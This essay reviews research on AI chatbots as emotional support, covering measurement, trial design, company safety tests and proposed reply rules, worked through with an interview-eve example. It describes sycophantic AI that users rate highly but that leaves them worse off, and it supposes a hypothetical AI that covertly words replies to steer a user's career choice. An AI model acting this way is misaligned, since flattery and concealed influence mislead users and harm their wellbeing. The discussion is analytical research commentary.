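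Nobody has measured how much people benefit from having a chatbot available, but the experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a rough idea of what they might lose by using one. Giving up AI raised reported support by 0.10 standard deviations. Zell and Stockus found a correlation of .24 between support and adjustment. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, the extra support would improve adjustment by only about 0.02 standard deviations, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. This may be why the participants' general wellbeing did not noticeably improve.

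So a small benefit from AI availability could offset a loss of this size. But the loss might be larger for people who use AI for comfort, or grow over years. The two kinds of support also aren't interchangeable, because a chatbot can't provide the practical help that people who are confident of their friends can count on, such as a lift home from hospital or a place to sleep after a breakup.

The balance should also differ between people. Those with few others to turn to gained the most from offers of help they didn't use, and they have less human support to lose. This suggests that having AI available would help isolated people most, but the evidence on chatbots doesn't clearly support this. Among Character.AI users, isolated people who used chatbots intensely were the ones who reported poor wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the strength of a person's social network changed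 the main effects of sycophantic AI.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* similarly suggests that real-life support may determine whether AI support adds to human contact or replaces it. But the study measured real-life support only at the start, so it could not show whether that support weakened as students relied more on AI.

The friends of people who use AI may lose support too. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend has less company and fewer chances to confide. Even a friend who has never used a chatbot may then come to doubt that they could get help if they needed it.

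## What to measure besides user satisfaction

People's ratings of support can be misleading, as in the speech experiments, where participants gave higher ratings to the helpers who did more harm. Users can also prefer an AI that serves them less well. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. Of the participants, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic AI, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

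In the three-week trial by the same team, people rated conversations with the sycophantic AI as more helpful and felt better after them. Yet they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI. A company that chose between the two based on users' ratings after each conversation would have picked the sycophantic one.

Ratings can also miss changes that matter only to a few users. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, where the summaries should make little difference, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary conversations worse, but it can't show whether they help someone in danger.

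Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it shows whether people liked a conversation, felt understood and would come back. Low ratings quickly reveal replies that are rude or miss the point. Feeling understood also seems to be one of the conditions under which support that people notice helps them. But satisfaction ratings describe only the conversation, and someone can enjoy a conversation that leaves them no better able to deal with their problem the next day.

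### A set of measures

The table lists eleven outcomes that a trial of AI comfort could measure. "Follow-up" means a survey at least two weeks after the trial ends.

| Outcome | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day distress | Short ratings of sadness and anxiety, as in the bar exam diaries | Every afternoon and evening |
| Perceived availability of human support | The ISEL | Start, end and follow-up |
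| Perceived availability of AI support | ISEL statements reworded to refer to an AI | Start, end and follow-up |
| Confidence in coping | Questions about feeling competent, plus a rating of how well the person can handle today's main problem | Start, end and follow-up for the first, daily for the second |
| Progress on the problem | A rating of progress on a problem named at the start, and a note of any step taken | Weekly and at follow-up |
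| Momentary loneliness | A 100-point rating | Just before and after a conversation |
| Lasting loneliness | The UCLA Loneliness Scale | Start, end and follow-up |
| Contact with people | Number of people spoken to and time spent socialising | Daily |
| Support given to others | Whether the person listened to or comforted someone | Daily |
| Reliance | Questions about difficulty cutting down and whom the person would turn to first, plus usage records | Start, end and follow-up |
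| Distress when the AI is unavailable | The daily distress ratings, during planned breaks from the AI | Before, during and after each break |

The experiment in which people gave up AI shows why a follow-up matters. At the end of the two weeks, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in how competent the two groups felt, but two weeks later, people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent than the control group, by 0.18 standard deviations. The questionnaire measured competence in general, so a trial of AI comfort also needs a question about the problem that is upsetting the person.

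Human and AI support need separate scores because one could replace the other without changing a combined score. A woman who starts to trust a chatbot and stops trusting her sister might still say she has "someone to talk to."

Wang-Sun and colleagues developed a 26-item AI-Support Scale, with separate scores for emotional and esteem support, companionship, information and practical help. Internal consistency for each part was between .83 and .90. But the scale measures how much people draw on AI for support, so it may give a low score to someone who rarely opens a chatbot but finds it reassuring to have one. Reworded ISEL statements would come closer to measuring the availability of support, though researchers would have to check that they work for AI.

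Progress and support given to others are harder to measure. Researchers could phone people about their progress, as Girme and colleagues did, but more often. A cheerful person may overrate their progress, so it helps to ask about something concrete, such as whether they have called the landlord. People may also overstate how much they help their friends, so researchers could check by asking a friend or partner whether they are getting less support than before.

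Reliance is different from frequent use. Someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work might give it up easily, while someone who uses it only during panic attacks might not. Researchers can detect this difference by asking users to take a planned break, but they need to compare the results with those of people who never had the AI.

Suppose stressful days raise distress by 2 points when people have the AI and by 4 points during a break. If stressful days also raise distress by 4 points among people who never had the AI, it was protecting its users and the break removed that protection. If the increase among people who never had it is only 3 points, users are worse off without the AI than if they had never started. Wang-Sun and colleagues describe strong reactions to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, but those reactions could fit either case.

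The two-week break in Zhao and colleagues' experiment mostly involved people who used AI for practical tasks. With people who depend on AI for comfort, researchers should keep breaks short, announce them in advance and arrange other help.

Measuring eleven outcomes raises the risk of a false positive. If AI comfort had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 43 percent chance that at least one result reached the usual 5 percent significance threshold. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome in advance. Next-day distress is the best choice for a trial of comfort, because a conversation can feel comforting without reducing distress the next day.

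### Using conversation logs in place of a partner's diary

In the bar exam studies, partners kept a diary of the support they gave. With an AI, a log of the conversation can do the same job, and is more complete than a partner's memory. Researchers could ask users each evening whether they had received comfort from the AI that day, and separately look for comfort in the log. The model would then be:

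next-day distress = a + b(distress this afternoon) + c(comfort delivered) + d(comfort noticed) + e(stress today)

"Comfort delivered" equals 1 if the log contains a comforting reply that evening, and "comfort noticed" equals 1 if the user reports one. The coefficient *c* is the change in distress when the user received comfort but did not regard it as support, and *c* + *d* is the change when they did. If the pattern from the first bar exam study holds for AI, *c* will be negative and *d* positive.

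Users read every reply, so when they don't notice comfort, it is usually because it doesn't seem like comfort. For example, a chatbot fixing a spreadsheet might mention that most people make mistakes with the formula. A user who had been feeling stupid may feel better without thinking of the remark as support.

Researchers should compare each person's evenings with one another, since heavy users may differ from light users in many ways. They also need a rating of how bad each day was, which the bar exam diaries lacked. Even then, people may turn to the AI on days that are about to get worse, so researchers could randomly decide each evening whether the AI comforts the user openly or only through the way it helps.

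The weak point is that coders have to decide which replies count as comfort. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Spotting comfort may be easier than judging whether a reply is good, but coders will still disagree about a remark like the one about the formula.

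A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose the true coefficients match those in the first bar exam study, −0.16 for delivered comfort and 0.11 for noticed comfort. Suppose also that each kind occurs on half of all evenings, and that both are present or both absent on 75 percent of evenings. If two coders agree 74 percent of the time and their errors are random and independent, each is wrong about 15 percent of the time. With one coder's labels, the model's estimates would average −0.09 for delivered comfort and 0.06 for noticed comfort.

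The errors therefore reduce the estimated harm from noticing comfort by nearly half, even though they affect only the labels for delivered comfort. When a coder misses comfort that the user noticed, the model attributes some of that comfort's benefit to the noticing. Researchers can reduce this bias by using several coders who don't know what the user reported, and by checking whether the results change when they count only the obvious cases.

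### A trial that separates availability from comfort

The diary model would show what happens after comforting conversations, but not whether it helps to know that an AI is there. A trial could test both by crossing two random assignments before a stressful event, such as a speech:

| | Comfort given | No comfort given |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the AI is available | Both | Availability only |
| Not told | Comfort only | Neither |

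Everyone would learn about the speech, put away their phone and exchange messages with a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot would offer half of the participants comfort about the speech and discuss something neutral with the other half, such as their journey to the laboratory. The chat window would then close for everyone. Half of each group would be told that they could reopen it whenever they liked, and the rest would be told nothing about reopening it. Participants would rate their distress before the conversation, just before the speech and the next day.

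| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Being told reduces distress, with or without comfort | The belief that the AI is there protects people |
| Comfort increases distress, whether or not people are told | Comfort from an AI has a cost, as visible advice did in the speech experiments |
| Comfort helps only people who are not told | Comfort works partly by suggesting that the AI will be there |
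| Being told helps only people who received comfort | People must experience the AI's support before they find its availability reassuring |
| No differences | Neither has an effect, or the speech was not stressful, or people did not believe the AI was available |

To interpret the last result, researchers would need to ask participants just before the speech whether they thought they could get help from the AI.

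The comfort-only group is the hardest to create because someone who has just had a kind conversation with a chatbot may assume they can go back to it. Telling them they can't would correct this assumption but might feel like a refusal, and hearing nothing may itself be worrying, as O'Donovan and Hughes pointed out. A second comparison group that hears a neutral explanation for the closed window would show how much this matters.

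The availability-only group has the opposite problem, since some people in it will reopen the window and get comfort. Nobody did the equivalent in the short anagram experiment, but many people would in a trial lasting weeks. Researchers should keep these people in the analysis, because they are probably the most distressed, and leaving them out would make availability look better than it is.

The "neither" group is easy to create in a laboratory but not in daily life, where most people can open ChatGPT on their phone. Zhao and colleagues partly solved this with a blocking browser extension, but 19 percent of the people in their two-week group who completed the final survey still did not fully comply.

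This trial would give comfort to people who hadn't asked for it, so any harm it found might not apply to people who do ask. Everyone would also face the speech, so the trial could show that availability helps people under stress but not that it buffers stress. Testing for buffering would require adding groups that do an easy task instead.

### How many people a trial needs

The effects in trials of chatbots have been small, so detecting them takes many participants. For a comparison between two equal groups, the usual calculation is:

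people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires 392 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 requires four times as many, or 1,568.

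A trial needs fewer people if researchers measure everyone's distress beforehand, because they can then adjust for how distressed each person already was. If scores before and after correlate at *r*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.7, that multiplier is 0.51, so about 800 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.1. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs about 1,180 per group.

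In the two-by-two trial, half of the participants are told about the AI and half are not. With 1,600 participants in total, the trial could detect a difference of 0.1 from being told and a difference of 0.1 from comfort. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effect of comfort on people who are told and its effect on people who aren't would take four times as many participants, or 6,400. The third and fourth results in the table above depend on this comparison, so a trial of realistic size could identify them only if the difference were large.

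The next table applies the same formula to earlier trials, assuming equal groups. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between scores before and after.

| Study | People per group | Smallest difference the study could reliably detect | With adjustment for starting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Li and colleagues | 99 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Cachia and colleagues | 243 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
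| Zhao and colleagues | 250 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Fang and colleagues | 327 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | 341 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,014 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Only the trial by Kirk and colleagues was large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.1. The trials by Li and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano could easily have missed a difference of 0.2, which would be worth having if millions of people used the chatbot.

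Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect a difference of 0.3 and found a difference of 0.10 in loneliness. They could detect the smaller difference partly because they measured loneliness five times. Judging from the published p-value, this and their other adjustments roughly halved the uncertainty compared with a single comparison at the end. Repeated measurement can therefore be cheaper than recruiting more people. Still, the study had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, and small differences that just reach significance in such studies tend to be overestimates.

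### What AI companies measure now

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The company looks for signs that someone has become exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that possible signs of heightened attachment appeared in 0.15 percent of weekly users, which would be roughly a million people.

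This estimate is based on what people write, so it will miss those who rely heavily on ChatGPT without saying so. It also covers far fewer people than those who look for comfort, most of whom probably never write anything that suggests an exclusive attachment. OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether looking for comfort makes these people feel better or worse.

In the first version of its tests, OpenAI had language models grade whether ChatGPT's replies broke its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 complied 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o on 507 replies found that the update gave 42 percent fewer undesirable ones. OpenAI also measures live conversations, because the test conversations are close to a worst case and often contain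 bad replies from older models.

A reply can meet such a standard and still encourage someone to keep talking to the AI. OpenAI published an example in which a user says they prefer talking to AI. ChatGPT encourages them to connect with other people, but ends by asking what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that this invites the user to compliment ChatGPT. The question could also help the user work out what is missing from their friendships. Researchers can't tell which effect is stronger by grading the reply, but they might find out by asking users a week later whether they had spoken to a friend.

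Newer tests simulate whole conversations, with an AI playing a difficult user who reacts to each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 96.3 percent of the model's messages complied with the policies on emotional reliance, down from 99.5 percent for its predecessor. The share that broke them rose about sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.7 percent, but the change was not statistically significant, so the test is too imprecise to distinguish an increase of this size from chance. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

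OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test and on a separate one for users under 18. It also covers Dots, agents that work continuously and can follow up by text message or email. OpenAI tested whether Dots resist malicious instructions, respect limits on what they may do and remain easy to monitor, but the section on Dots includes no test of emotional reliance. The simulated conversations were with the underlying model, so they may not show what happens when an agent contacts someone first and offers unrequested support, the kind that did harm in the speech experiments.

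Anthropic's published tests concentrate on more acute risks than emotional reliance. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts mental health evaluations under two headings, "suicide and self-harm" and "disordered eating", with no separate heading for reliance. In earlier tests, Anthropic checked how Claude answered single messages about suicide or self-harm, including ambiguous ones.

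Independent benchmarks for mental health conversations also tend to use simulated users and have an AI judge the replies. They can be used to compare companies, but they can't measure how a conversation affects a real person the next day. De Freitas describes research on what happens when people try to leave companion apps, which comes closer to measuring reliance.

None of these company tests measure next-day distress, confidence in coping or whether users believe other people would help them, so a model could pass them all and leave its users more distressed the next day. The tests are still useful because a company can run them before release, without exposing anyone to a harmful reply.

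Companies could easily find out, since they already try new models on some users before a full release. They could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions and ask them one question about distress the next day. If 5 percent answered, a company would need to ask about 31,000 people per version to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The main risk is that one version might change who answers, for example by driving away its unhappiest users.

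## How an AI should respond to a person in distress

Research on social support suggests seven rules for how an AI should reply to someone who is upset. Most are based on studies of people helping people, so the table shows how directly researchers have tested each one.

| Rule | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the person wants comfort or advice | Help that a person asked for should imply less about their ability to cope | Inferred, since the closest test with AI used imagined office tasks |
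| Show understanding of the particulars | Noticed support does better when the recipient feels understood | Tested with AI, but only for relief straight after a conversation |
| Avoid implying that the person can't cope | This implication made advice harmful before a speech | Tested only with people |
| Leave the person the credit for solutions | Support helps more when it leaves people feeling capable | Inferred from studies of people |
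| Move from validation to a new perspective when the person is ready | Empathy brings people closer, but a new interpretation helps them recover | New interpretations tested with people and with AI, timing inferred |
| Make it clear that help is available without prompting more use | An offer of help can reduce stress even if nobody takes it up | Tested only with people |
| Make room for other people | Friends can give practical help and company that an AI can't | Partly tested with AI, in the trial of an app that encouraged contact |

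A person's message often shows what kind of help they want. Someone who asks how to word an email wants the email. When it isn't clear, the AI can ask, or offer a little comfort and a little advice and see which the person takes up. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with recent mental health problems rated the importance of an AI asking what kind of help they wanted at 4.07 out of 5. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, tested support from groups of AI agents and found that how effective people thought the support was depended much more on the mix of care and advice than on the number of agents. But people's opinions of the support don't show which mix leaves them less distressed.

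Showing understanding is different from being warm. A reply that responds to the one detail the person is dreading can show understanding with hardly any emotional language. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked about seven qualities, respondents rated emotional warmth lowest (3.99) and honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest (4.46). The gap is less than half a point, so people seem to want both warmth and honesty.

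The stress chatbot built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is a useful model for leaving people the credit for their own insights. The researchers instructed it not to give advice or suggest new interpretations. It acknowledged what employees wrote, asked for missing details, and then asked questions that led them to their own interpretations. These questions came last because people find it hard to re-examine a thought before they have described the situation and their feelings about it. One question was whether the event justified the intensity of the person's thoughts and feelings, which could easily sound like an accusation of overreacting in the first minute of a conversation.

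An AI mostly has to guess when someone is ready for another perspective. Someone upset with their manager, for example, may be ready once they start to wonder what the manager was thinking, but probably isn't while they are still describing what happened. The AI can also ask whether they want another perspective, and respect their answer if they say no.

An AI can signal availability by ending with a statement that the person can come back to the subject, without asking another question. What it says should be true. Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers to state a system's limits on memory, privacy and availability, and to avoid promising that it will always be there.

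Their survey also suggests that it matters whom the AI recommends contacting. Respondents whose AI suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.66 to 1.86), although nearly everyone who received one approved of it. The link between suggesting a trusted person and contacting one is a correlation and may not be causal, since someone who mentions a kind sister gives the AI a person to suggest and may well have called her anyway.

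### The night before a job interview

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at eleven at night: "Interview at nine tomorrow. I keep thinking I'll freeze when they ask why I left my last job." She doesn't say whether she wants comfort or help with her answer. The tables go through three possible replies line by line, and everything in the right-hand columns is a prediction.

| Effusive reassurance | Likely effect |
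|---|---|
| "Oh no, you must be feeling so overwhelmed!" | It shows care, but "overwhelmed" goes further than she did and may make her wonder how badly she is coping. |
| "You're amazing, and you're going to smash it." | It may feel good, but it ignores the question she dreads and leaves her expecting to freeze. The AI also can't know that it's true. |
| "I'm always here, so let's talk for as long as you need. What's worrying you most?" | Knowing that help is there may calm her. The invitation and the question keep her awake and thinking about the interview. |

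| Unasked-for advice | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "You need a proper strategy for that question." | It implies that she doesn't have one, and it decides for her what to do with the evening. |
| "Write a three-sentence answer and rehearse it ten times tonight." | The advice may be useful, and she may have wanted it. But if the answer goes well, the AI gets some of the credit. |
| "People who freeze usually haven't prepared enough." | It suggests that freezing would be her own fault and makes her think about it more. |

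| Responsive and indirect help | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "That's an awkward question to have waiting for you at nine." | It shows understanding of her particular worry and puts the difficulty in the question, not in her. |
| "A lot of people give the old job one sentence, then talk about what drew them to the new one." | It presents the advice as something other people do, so it implies little about her ability. |
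| "What would your one sentence be?" | It treats her as able to answer and leaves her the credit for the wording. |
| "Or if you'd rather leave it until the morning, we can do it then." | It gives her control and makes it easy to stop, while letting her know she can still get help. |

The effusive reply might well get the highest rating that night, as sycophantic AI tends to. The indirect reply should leave her more confident in the morning. But she may only want to hear that things will be all right, and then a question about her one sentence will feel like homework. If she answers that she just needs to calm down, the AI should stop asking questions and comfort her openly. In the study by Girme and colleagues, open comfort suited people who were at least mildly upset. The effusive reply would be much better without "overwhelmed" and its last line. If she had asked for a plan, the advice's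 only clear mistake would be its last line.

None of the replies mentions another person. That is probably right at eleven at night, but a few days earlier the AI could have asked whether she knew anyone who would do a practice interview with her.

Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning participants to receive one of the replies on the evening before a mock interview, then measuring their sleep, distress and confidence the next morning. Changing one line at a time would show which lines matter, but would take far more participants.

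### Tactful wording and concealed influence

An AI can copy the indirectness of invisible support, but it can't honestly use all the methods human helpers use. In the speech experiments, the invisible helper pretended to need the advice herself. Partners in Howland and Simpson's study could use their own experience as an example. A chatbot has never had a job interview, so it would have to make one up. Even a general statement like "a lot of people give the old job one sentence" is honest only if it's true.

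An AI can tactfully change how a true statement sounds without using concealed influence, which works only while the person doesn't know what the AI is doing or why. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the person asking what the AI is doing. If the woman asks, "Are you trying to stop me worrying?", the AI can say yes and explain that it mentioned other people so that she wouldn't feel lectured. She might be slightly irritated, but the advice would still be useful. Suppose instead that the AI has decided she should stay in her old line of work, and words every reply to make the new job sound worse. If she found out, she would have good reason to distrust everything it had told her.

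Anthropic applies a similar test. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document describing the values and behaviour that the company wants its assistant to have. In that document, Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI commits not to allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI kept this commitment when it revised the document in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

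Memory is a harder case. Mowshowitz describes new instructions for the model to use what it knows about a person silently or naturally where possible. If a chatbot remembers that the woman panicked before her last interview, it might choose gentler words tonight without saying why. This would just be tact in a friend, and an AI can do it honestly if she knows that it keeps memories and can find out which ones it has used.

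Being honest may reduce the benefit, because Howland and Simpson's results suggest that help may work better partly because people don't notice it. An AI could keep part of this effect by asking people, when they set up the app, for general permission to make indirect suggestions when they are upset. They would then know about the practice without noticing each instance. Researchers could measure how much honesty reduces the benefit by telling only half of the participants beforehand and explaining the practice to the rest afterwards.

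### AI that helps a friend find the words

AI can also help a human supporter write a message, and the supporter then has to decide whether to tell the recipient. In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced that Koko had used the language model GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than ones that people had written alone. But Morris reported that the messages stopped working once recipients learned that a machine had helped write them.

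Critics objected that people seeking help had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Morris replied that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge. He announced the results on social media rather than in a published trial, so they are weak evidence about how much disclosure matters.

In *Human–AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied 300 supporters from the platform TalkLife. Some wrote with the help of HAILEY, a system that suggested changes to their drafts. Their replies scored 19.6 percent higher for empathy than replies by people who wrote alone. Among supporters who found it difficult to give support, the gain was 38.9 percent. The supporters answered existing posts away from the live platform, so nobody in distress received a reply or learned that an AI had helped.

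The drop Morris described is more believable now that Rubin and colleagues have found a similar one among people who suspected AI had helped with a reply. The recipient can't tell whether a friend spent ten minutes with a chatbot looking for the right words or pasted in the first thing it produced.

This suggests that an AI should help the supporter think and leave the writing to them. It could point out that a draft gives advice to someone who seemed to want sympathy, or ask what the friend found helpful last time. The words would still be the supporter's own, and there would be less to disclose. A support service whose users don't know who is writing to them should explain the AI's role before they ask for help. Disclosure may make its messages less comforting, but people who discover the AI's role later will probably mind more, because they will also feel misled.

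### Agents that do chores or check in

An agent with access to someone's accounts could give practical help that a conversation can't. The day before the interview, it might check the trains and reschedule a haircut that clashes with it. This is the closest an AI comes to a spouse quietly taking over the school run. In the bar exam diaries, practical help from partners was associated with less tiredness, but whether help from an agent has the same effect is untested.

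A spouse usually knows which appointments matter, but an AI agent may not. Moving the wrong one adds to the person's problems, and finding that their week was changed without their knowledge may make them feel less in control. The person can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance which kinds of task the agent may do. For example, they might let it rearrange anything except medical appointments and spend up to £30. The agent should also prefer actions it can undo, and keep a list of its actions that the person can read at any time.

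Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's rules now let users explicitly override the principle that an agent should control and communicate side effects. A user could therefore ask an agent to deal with small things without announcing each one.

Checking in on someone unprompted is riskier than doing a chore, because it offers comfort they didn't request. Asking permission at that moment may not help, since it made no detectable difference in Harari and Amir's PowerPoint experiment. The agent should therefore probably get consent earlier, when the person is calm and can choose the occasion. If the woman says, "Message me at noon and ask how it went," the check-in becomes support she has asked for. The agent should send one message that doesn't need an answer. If she ignores it and the agent writes again to ask whether she is all right, she may feel guilty, as users of companion apps can when they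 try to leave.

### When clear help comes before tact

When someone may be in danger, an AI should make its help obvious, because people can't use help they fail to recognise. Obvious help can leave a person feeling less capable for an evening, but that matters much less than the risk of death. If someone says they are thinking about suicide, the AI should acknowledge it, ask whether they are in immediate danger and tell them plainly how to reach a person who can help.

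Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six replies to such a message. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources, which ranked ahead of showing the resources immediately. Respondents disagreed about connecting the person to a human straight away, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last.

The researchers also compared the ranks of the three replies that offered resources or a handover with those of the three that kept engaging with the person. The score ranges from −3 to 3, and a positive score means the respondent preferred resources or a handover. It averaged 1.30 among respondents with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with any, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people most likely to need a handover therefore had the weakest preference for replies offering resources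 or a handover, and on average were neutral.

These preferences suggest that a hotline number on its own will often fail, though they concern an imagined message and so don't show which reply keeps people safe. About a fifth of respondents (21.3 percent) had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that if they went into hospital, nobody would be there for their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. An AI can give the number, then ask what makes it hard to call and explain what a call would involve.

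Helping people organise their thoughts may also be useful in a crisis. Among the 98 people who answered a question about delaying action on suicidal or self-harm urges, this was the AI behaviour most strongly linked to having delayed (r = .39).

Risk isn't always obvious from a message. Varadarajan and colleagues describe research in which AI models responded appropriately to questions about suicide when the risk was very high or very low, but departed from expert judgement when it was in between. An AI that isn't sure should ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide.

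People can also decide before a crisis whom to involve. OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026) introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult name one friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may notify that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern about self-harm. Only people who have turned the feature on have given this consent in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warned that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

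The AI should be equally clear when someone is seriously mistaken. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. In it, the AI takes the fear seriously but says that no aircraft or outside force can steal thoughts. It then offers exercises to calm the panic and suggests people to talk to. Finally, it asks which part feels most frightening. The answer could help it judge the danger, but the question may also draw the user straight back to the belief.

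The woman with the interview may also need plain speaking. If her one-sentence explanation is that she chose to leave her job, when her employer dismissed her, the AI should tell her that the interviewer may find out. She could too easily miss the point if the AI only remarked on what a lot of people do.

### What companies and psychologists advise

Much of this agrees with what AI companies now publish. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the spec organised around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This closely resembles the kind of support that worked well in the studies by Zee and colleagues.

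The new Spec also advises models on offering a different perspective. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as their decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The message about the interview is a difficult case because comfort, advice and a good night's sleep would all serve the woman's interests.

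OpenAI intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. During long sessions, it shows a message asking whether it is a good time for a break. Because that message can appear in the middle of a painful story, a reply that brings the conversation to a natural end should work better. For users under 18, OpenAI's principles include encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources.

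Anthropic's constitution includes guidance similar to the rule about making room for other people. It allows Claude to support someone who relies on Claude emotionally, while showing that Claude cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always act as the constitution describes.

The American Psychological Association is more cautious and has called general-purpose chatbots "unpredictable" in crisis management, as Varadarajan and colleagues report. They add that most recommendations from researchers are for AI to assist practitioners, not to deliver treatment alone or serve as a crisis resource. The seven rules are compatible with this as long as the AI directs people in danger to human help and doesn't present its comfort as therapy. The survey gives some support for the second condition. Only 34 percent of respondents wanted an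 AI to act like a therapist, and acting like a therapist had the strongest link with reliance on AI of the behaviours the researchers examined (r = .33).

### People with nobody to ring

One objection to encouraging people to turn to others is that it fails those who have no one. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3 percent of respondents (about 33 people) said AI was the only support they used, and 70 percent of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Telling someone in this position to ring a friend may remind them that they don't have one, and may sound like a polite refusal to help. Some people have family they could ring, but their family is the cause of their distress.

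The objection is a good reason not to offer a referral in place of comfort. An AI can comfort the person first, then ask whether there is anyone they feel safe with. If there is, Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that the AI could help them draft a short request for support or rehearse a difficult conversation. It shouldn't promise that the other person will respond well, or treat reluctance to reach out as a failure.

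If the person has nobody, the AI can help look for a first contact, such as a support group, an evening class or a former colleague. The contact doesn't have to begin as a friendship. In the trial by Li and colleagues, texting a stranger made new students less lonely, although the researchers had found the stranger for them.

If the person still says no to contacting friends, the AI should drop the subject and keep helping. Anthropic's constitution lets users tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk, and the same should apply to suggestions about friends. When someone has no human support, an AI has little to displace, and withholding comfort to push them towards other people could easily leave them with no support at all.
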